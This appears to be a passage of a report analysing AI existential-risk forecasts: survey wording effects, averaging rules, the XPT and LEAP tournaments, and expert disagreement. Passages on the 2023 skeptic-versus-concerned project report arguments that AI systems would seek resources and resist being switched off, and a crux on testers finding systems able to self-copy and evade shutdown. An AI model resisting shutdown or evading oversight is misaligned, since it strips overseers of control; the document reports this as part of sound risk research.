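Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. Respondents who named years tended to give earlier forecasts across the survey's milestones in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

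These differences also affect estimates of extreme outcomes. Suppose someone thinks that machines able to do all human work would bring a 10% risk of catastrophe soon after they arrived. In Adamczewski's recalculation, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while full automation has a 20% chance by 2051. The risk by the middle of the century is then about 5% with the HLMI wording and 2% with the full automation wording. The same arithmetic applies to any cures or economic boom that would depend on such machines.

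Adamczewski finds that the HLMI results have received far more publicity, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date. He prefers to pool the answers to both questions, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling doesn't explain why the answers conflict, but it stops writers from choosing whichever date suits them. He also recommends showing how far respondents disagree. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

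### Percentages and odds

A change of wording had a far greater effect on members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest between subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

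In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the organisers showed participants ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. The median became 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

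The first AI figure is 600,000 times the second. With today's population, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government would make AI safety one of its main priorities if it took the first figure literally, but would probably ignore extinction altogether if it took the second literally.

The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples at once. A commenter on the announcement suggested a way to separate their effects. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of death by lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples caused the drop, the first group's estimates would be very low and the second group's would not.

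The odds format may explain a little of the drop. People generally find a "5% chance" less worrying than "1 in 20 people", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone with a fixed level of worry might therefore choose a lower probability when answering in odds. This effect is unlikely to lower answers by a factor of 600,000, so the rare examples probably caused most of the drop.

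Research conflicts on whether people understand probabilities or frequencies better, so it gives no clear reason to trust answers in one format over the other. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes an experiment in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier findings.

Neither of the graduates' answers is a convincing measure of belief. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests using frequencies for small risks, because percentages below 1% need a decimal and are awkward to express. But an answer of 1 in 30 million means that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 than a particular newborn is to become president. Few people could have grounds for so much confidence. Most of the graduates probably thought "unlikely", without a specific number, and then took one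 from the range that the question brought to mind.

AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but nobody seems to have run the experiment on them. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace argues that their 5% median can't be a misstatement of a tiny risk. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many other respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are even harder to explain this way. She adds that she knows of only one observation of the odds effect, and that lower answers wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

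Grace's argument about whole numbers works against rounding, but less well against suggestion. A respondent with only a vague sense that extinction is unlikely has no real guess to round, and might answer 5% on a percentage scale but 1 in 10,000 after seeing a list of rare accidents. Grace also expects people who think longer about AI risk to come across more examples of rare events. If such examples lowered estimates, these people should give lower numbers than others. They don't, but they may have thought about the risk longer because they were already worried.

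An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. The employee reasoned that most of the experts already had views on the risks and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect among experts could cut their estimates by a factor of 10,000.

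Asking for a comparison might measure people's beliefs more accurately than either format. Researchers could ask whether extinction from AI by 2100 is more or less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack (about 2%). They could then repeat the question with rarer or more common events until the respondent found the two equally likely. Respondents would not have to produce a number, but the first comparison might still influence their answers.

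### Ten answers and three averages

Even when people answer precisely and sincerely, the overall estimate depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose ten people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.6%, and the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together) is about 3.1%. Making one person's answer more extreme also affects the three results differently.

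| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.6% | 16.6% | 18.5% |
| Geometric mean | 3.1% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The mean suits someone who thinks each of the ten people is equally likely to be right and wants to know the expected loss. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $1.66 trillion, whereas an insurer who used the median would budget for only $500 billion. However, the answers of the two most worried people make up 72% of the total, so the mean is badly wrong if they misunderstood the question.

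The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. It describes a typical respondent's view well, and a few joking or careless answers can't move it far. But it would remain 5% even if the four most worried people all said 99%, so a planner who needs to prepare for the possibility that the worried minority is right should not rely on it.

The geometric mean depends on the ratios between estimates, so lowering one person's estimate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the result by the same proportion as lowering it from 10% to 1%. This makes sense if the people with very low estimates have good evidence for them, as engineers might after decades of recording failures, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophe. A single estimate of zero also makes the result zero, however high the other estimates are.

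Forecasters often use a variant, the geometric mean of odds. The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% becomes odds of 4. For the ten answers above, this method gives 3.9%. Adamczewski uses a pair of forecasts, 1% and 10%, to show why the method appeals to theorists. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. He thinks the method is advisable only if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value.

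Adamczewski couldn't use it directly on the AI Impacts timing forecasts, because many of the curves he fitted to people's answers gave probabilities of practically 0% or 100%. One remedy is to replace the most extreme values with milder ones, but the choice of cut-off then largely determines the answer. He used the median for his main estimate, mostly for convenience, and has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

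The invented answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.6%, close to the 5% and 16.2% from AI researchers' real answers about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances". A journalist could truthfully report that the average researcher sees a risk of 5%, using the median, or 16%, using the mean.

The purpose of an estimate also determines which differences matter. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the XPT research, compares estimates of 3% and 0.3%. This difference matters when calculating expected damage, because the higher estimate makes the result ten times larger. The difference between 50% and 60% may matter less there, although it is more than three times as wide in percentage points. If the aim is instead to keep a risk below a limit such as 5%, each estimate's position relative to the limit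 matters. In the ten-person example, the mean is well above that limit, the median is on it and the geometric mean is below it.

Wording and averaging can also amplify each other's effects. Suppose the five least worried people gave estimates 1,000 times lower when answering in odds, while the other five didn't change theirs. The mean would fall from 16.6% to 15.5%, the median would halve to 2.5%, and the geometric mean would fall from 3.1% to 0.1%. The mean is therefore less sensitive to how people express very small risks, but it depends more on whether the high answers are sound.

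### A vote share reported as a probability

In November 2025, after readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on LEAP, its expert panel. The report had stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The panelists had actually predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The corrected report states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

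A predicted vote share is different from a probability of winning. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of victory might be 90%. Similarly, two panelists can both answer 23% for the rapid scenario but disagree about its chance of being the most popular choice. One is sure that 23% of the panel will choose it and most of the rest will choose the moderate scenario, so she thinks it has almost no chance of being the most popular. The other sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will, so he gives it a 23% chance of being the most popular.

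The experts' probability that the rapid scenario wins could also be much higher than 23%. With three scenarios, the winner needs more than a third of the votes. If 23% is the average vote share that experts expect for the rapid scenario, their probability that it wins could be anything from zero to about 69%.

Panelists could also decide that the rapid scenario was the closest match even if some of the things it described hadn't happened. It included prize-worthy novels written by AI, new cancer treatments and software that outcompetes any human engineer.

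The mistake matters for estimates of catastrophe that assume rapid progress, such as the LEAP experts' median of 10% by 2100. If the chance of rapid progress could be anywhere from zero to 69%, the risk from worlds with rapid progress could be anywhere from zero to 6.9%. Treating 23% as the chance of rapid progress gives a single figure of 2.3%, which hides that range.

### An audience that chose to come

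Who answers a survey can affect its results more than the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation in which he raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward.

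About 180 people attended the talk. Of these, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89. Before the talk, the median answer for the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. Kestin and Soares had adapted the question about "future AI advances" from AI Impacts, whose respondents had given a median of 5%.

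Most of that gap probably comes from self-selection, since people who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to take its argument seriously. The questions also differed. The Harvard version told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which rules out governments stepping in. It also offered seven ranges instead of an empty box. Only one range lay below 5%, and the middle one was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who had no idea. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI advanced a great deal in between.

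After the event, the median moved to the 60–80% range, raising its midpoint from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range as before, 29 a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median rose more than the mean because it can only move by whole ranges, and those in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide.

Because the same people answered before and after, self-selection can explain why their estimates started so high but not why they rose during the evening. Newcomers changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade.

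Many people also became more confident in their answers. The average rating rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among those who had known little beforehand. They may have learned something, or an hour with a confident speaker may have made them surer of a guess. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, even though the answers were anonymous. A comparison group that heard an equally confident sceptic would help show how much of the change came from the arguments themselves.

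## Forecasting tournaments between experts and superforecasters

Participants in a forecasting tournament work on the same questions for weeks or months, explain their answers and compete for prizes. The largest tournament about existential risk is the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, with deadlines as late as 2100.

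The organisers wanted to combine the superforecasters' skill at prediction with the experts' knowledge of the subjects. The superforecasters had earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years, and most of the experts had no such record. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. Many of them probably arrived with firm views about extinction, since about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

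Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process. Participants first made private forecasts, then joined teams in which they read one another's reasoning, argued in writing and revised their forecasts. Each team also summarised the main arguments behind its members' forecasts. Some prizes went to people whose explanations made other participants' forecasts more accurate, which gave everyone a reason to persuade others as well as to forecast accurately.

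### Prizes for predicting other people

Tournament organisers can't wait until 2100 to score forecasts about that year, and people who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to be rewarded. For such questions, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed rewarding people for predicting what other good forecasters will say. They called scores against real outcomes the "gold standard" and scores from this method the "silver standard", which they advised treating warily.

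The XPT used a version of reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. In the basic design, organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use an example to explain why this might produce honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Each can lazily write zero, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they can win only by answering 500 million.

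Their formal model covers many forecasters. Each receives a noisy signal of the true value, θ, and can make the signal more precise by working harder. A forecaster who submits f loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth, which she cares about anyway, and π(f − m)² for missing the other forecasters' average, m, which determines her prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects the truth and the others to be:

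f = (α × E[θ] + π × E[m]) / (α + π)

A forecaster should report her own signal if everyone's signal is unbiased and the others report theirs honestly, because her signal is then her best guess of both θ and m. A larger prize also gives her a reason to work harder.

The assumption that the signals are unbiased is a weak point for existential risk. If everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, the average is wrong too, and a forecaster who knows better loses money by saying so. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people with strong records, which helps only if their skill carries over to the new subject. They worry less about private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%.

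They also tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, a second competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win only by lottery. Error was measured in units of the spread of scores in the lottery group, with lower scores being better. The median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group, so people who tried to match the panel were about as accurate as people who tried to be accurate. The matching group did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of forecasts.

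This is good evidence that the method makes people try, at least on questions about the next few weeks. But the panel they had to match was competing for prizes for accuracy against real outcomes, and no panel could compete that way on questions about 2050 or 2100. The XPT also collected people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's forecasts. The reciprocal score depended on the predictions of others, so a participant could apparently give any probability of extinction as their own forecast without losing money.

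### What the two groups forecast

The AI medians come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The threshold for catastrophe was the institute's usual one, the death of 10% of humanity, and any fall in the population below 5,000 also counted as extinction.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
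| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probabilities were about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe by 2100 and eight times for extinction by 2100. The ratio was even larger for the near future, at 200 for extinction by 2030.

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of the chance they gave AI. In the teams' discussions, people who doubted that AI could kill everyone cited the logistics, including the millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down. Others answered that an AI might have many possible weapons, including engineered pathogens, and might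 need to succeed only once.

The disagreement about probability had surprisingly little effect on priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The only exception in the surveys came after the tournament, when the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending.

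The same follow-up survey asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster answered 1%, and the AI experts answered 6%. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate, because the same people had earlier put extinction from AI at 0.225%. But the new question apparently covered extinction from any cause, which the median superforecaster in the tournament had already put at 1% and the median expert of any kind at 6%. It is therefore hard to tell whether assuming AGI raised anyone's estimate.

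Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks themselves. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. This could mean that better forecasters worry less, but the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts equally well.

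### Why so few people changed their minds

Scott Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind the tournament, which was that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgment, and the two groups would converge on good estimates. They did not converge, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite prizes for good arguments.

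Participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One waited more than a week for feedback on a forecast and had forgotten the reasoning behind it by then. This person also felt no connection to a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had never had a productive argument of this kind in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up a call. Alexander suspected that many participants had never been properly introduced to the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and couldn't absorb it while working on a dozen other questions.

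Many of the people who might have made that case also left early. 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. One commenter suggested that the experts who signed up for an odd and demanding project were unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity soon. If so, the remaining experts' 3% estimate is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, although it is lower than the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys.

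### The first answers arrive

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares those outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, with a median date of 2035. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance, with a median date of 2030.

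Three other questions were about scores on standard AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
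| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favor the experts' view of AI progress by almost 4 to 1 based on the Olympiad result alone (8.6 divided by 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, when all four stem from the rapid improvement of large language models.

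The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. A general belief that technology moves quickly would produce the same pattern, so the AI results alone don't prove that the experts understood AI better.

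Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the medians still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

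The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, but with only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a weak relationship.

The accuracy results weaken the case for deferring to either group. The main reason to trust superforecasters on extinction was their accuracy on other questions, and in this tournament they were no more accurate than the experts. The experts were less surprised by AI progress, but in both groups the more accurate forecasters didn't tend to give higher estimates of risk. Averaging the two groups' estimates is reasonable for someone with no other information, though these results don't show that the true probability lies between them.

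### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller and much more intensive project to test the explanation that people had not engaged enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved these participants. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups' medians doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

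Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other camp, summarised that person's views, and looked for "cruxes" with them. A crux was a question, usually with an answer by 2030, that would greatly change someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes. Everyone then spent ten minutes on each of 33 of the best and about an hour on each of four.

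The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Only part of this small convergence came from participants persuading one another. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

By the end, each side could list most of the other's main arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The skeptics held that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned group pointed to fast progress, commercial pressure to cut corners, and the unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also expected systems with very different goals to seek resources and resist being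 switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first claim, that survival requires many things to go right. This may be the most important argument of all, because it reverses the skeptics' first argument, that extinction requires many steps. Ten independent steps that are each 70% likely have only about a 3% chance of all happening, so the risk of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all ten and about 97% if survival does. People therefore need to agree on which outcome is the default before counting steps can settle the matter.

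The groups also disagreed when the question included catastrophes that left survivors. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, while the skeptical group's was 1%.

### Questions that would move each side

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by how much each answer would change a person's estimate, weighted by how likely that person thought the answer was. An event that would change estimates a lot can therefore rank low if people think it very unlikely. The skeptics said that two AI incidents with large and rising death tolls by 2030 would raise their median from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they gave such incidents only about a 0.2% chance. A low estimate also limits how much a person can expect to change it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because 10%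 of 1% already equals 0.1%.

The most informative question for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would, in 2030, put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and for the concerned group, whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. If the researchers did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. This suggests that both sides rely heavily on their own communities, which may be sensible, since trusted people usually change their minds for a reason.

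After that, the skeptics cared most about evidence of actual danger, such as technology capable of causing extinction or an AI that swings an election on its own initiative. The concerned group cared more about progress in AI safety and about war between major powers, and such a war would raise the group's median forecast to 40%. Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person on each side would learn nothing from whether US growth averages 4% or more through 2030, or whether the government requires testing before AI systems go into use.

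The question whose answer would most reduce the disagreement between the camps was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Estimate before the answer | If testers find these abilities | If they don't |
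|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the reduction is about 5%.

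This result is less encouraging because most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which nothing alarming turns up and Yael becomes less worried, while a positive finding would push the pair further apart. The expected gap also shrinks only because the combined 22% is lower than Yael's own 31.5%. By her own probabilities, she should expect her forecast to stay the same on average, as any consistent forecaster must. A single question can therefore do little to close the expected gap, even if its answer turns out to be very important. Several surprises together might do more, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

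The cruxes might have been poor questions. To find better ones, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named plausible events that would change it substantially. These events, arranged in order, form a conditional tree, which branches on whether each event happens. The interviewee gives a new probability of extinction for each branch.

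The team turned the interviews into 75 questions and had eight superforecasters judge how much each answer would change their minds. It then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative.

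The best 2030 question asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Its answer was worth only 3.55% as much as learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The best popular question was worth 0.28%. Carefully chosen questions are therefore a better guide to extinction risk than popular ones, but still not a very good one. The eight judges were all relatively skeptical, and experts more worried about AI might have ranked the questions differently.

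### The next thousand years

Expectations about the pace of AI progress explain only part of the disagreement. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking. The superforecasters' wrong forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad is therefore limited evidence against the skeptics' case, because most skeptics already expected very capable AI this century and still put the risk near one in a thousand.

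The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many less common tasks would continue to require humans.

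The groups' answers about severe harm over a thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%, but the groups may still disagree about what kind of harm to expect. The question counted extinction, a halving of the population because AI pursued the wrong goals, and average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. A skeptic who mostly expects misery could therefore give the same answer as a concerned participant who mostly expects extinction.

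Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the record of humans, a more intelligent species, wiping out many large mammals after arriving on new continents. Both are reasonable readings of history, though history has no example of a machine more intelligent than people. The skeptics also gave less weight to long chains of theoretical reasoning.

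A forecaster could give a low estimate and still be concerned. One skeptic thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

### Forecasting an event with no past cases

People normally come to trust tournament forecasters by checking many of their forecasts. If events that a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, there is some reason to trust the forecaster's next 10% estimate. Checking an estimate of 0.38% this way would take hundreds of comparable cases, and there are none for human extinction. A tournament also cannot show that someone who writes 0.38% holds a belief that precise. The experiment in which answering in odds greatly changed graduates' estimates gives reason to doubt it.

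Even the outcome in 2100 would reveal little about which group forecast better. The median probability that humanity would survive AI was 99.62% among superforecasters and 97% among experts. If humanity does survive, someone who had trusted the groups equally should then put 50.7% of their trust in the superforecasters. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. A global catastrophe caused by AI that left survivors would be more informative, because the experts' median probability for it was almost six times the superforecasters'.

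Short-run questions can be used instead, but they may favor one side's way of thinking. Predicting no change did well on the XPT's first 38 questions. The same approach would put the risk of extinction at zero, and it would be correct every year until extinction occurred. A good score on slow-moving quantities is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting sudden, unprecedented events.

Tournaments are better at ruling out simple explanations for disagreement. The 2023 project makes it hard to maintain that skeptics dismiss AI risk only because they haven't heard the arguments, or that concerned experts have never met an intelligent critic. Tournaments also record both sides' predictions before the outcomes are known. One XPT question, due to resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the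 experts 9%. If he does, the experts would again have been clearly more accurate about the pace of AI progress. But that might do little to change the minds of skeptics who already expected powerful AI this century and doubt that it will kill everyone.

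## Expert panels and AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

The XPT ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and most of its questions called for a single forecast of each outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years, repeating some questions as AI changes. LEAP also has people forecast the same outcome twice, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress.

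### The people on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. Of the experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. The organisers looked for people whom governments were likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers, staff at leading AI companies and analysts at think tanks.

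LEAP panelists receive a new survey every month. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each and the median superforecaster spent 90. Panelists earn more money for accurate forecasts, but only on questions that resolve early. LEAP therefore mixes short-range and long-range questions. The organisers can later check whether the most accurate short-range forecasters held different views about the distant future.

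Fewer than one in ten of the people on the organisers' lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone working on AI safety, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI companies were underrepresented, at 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such imbalances, the overall results hardly changed. But they ran that check on the first three surveys, which covered AI progress, science and adoption. Ties to effective altruism could well matter more for the later forecasts of catastrophe.

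### Catastrophe after slow and rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses three scenarios for 2030 much like LEAP's. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

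In LEAP's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity). The table gives the experts' medians. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contains the forecasts made without an assumption about progress.

| Assumed AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
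|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. Readers who disagree with the panel about the pace of AI progress can still use its conditional forecasts. For example, someone who gives slow and rapid progress a 50% chance each would get a 6% risk by 2100.

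The gap between the rows doesn't measure the effect of speed alone, because a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation, either of which could raise the risk. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to count, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

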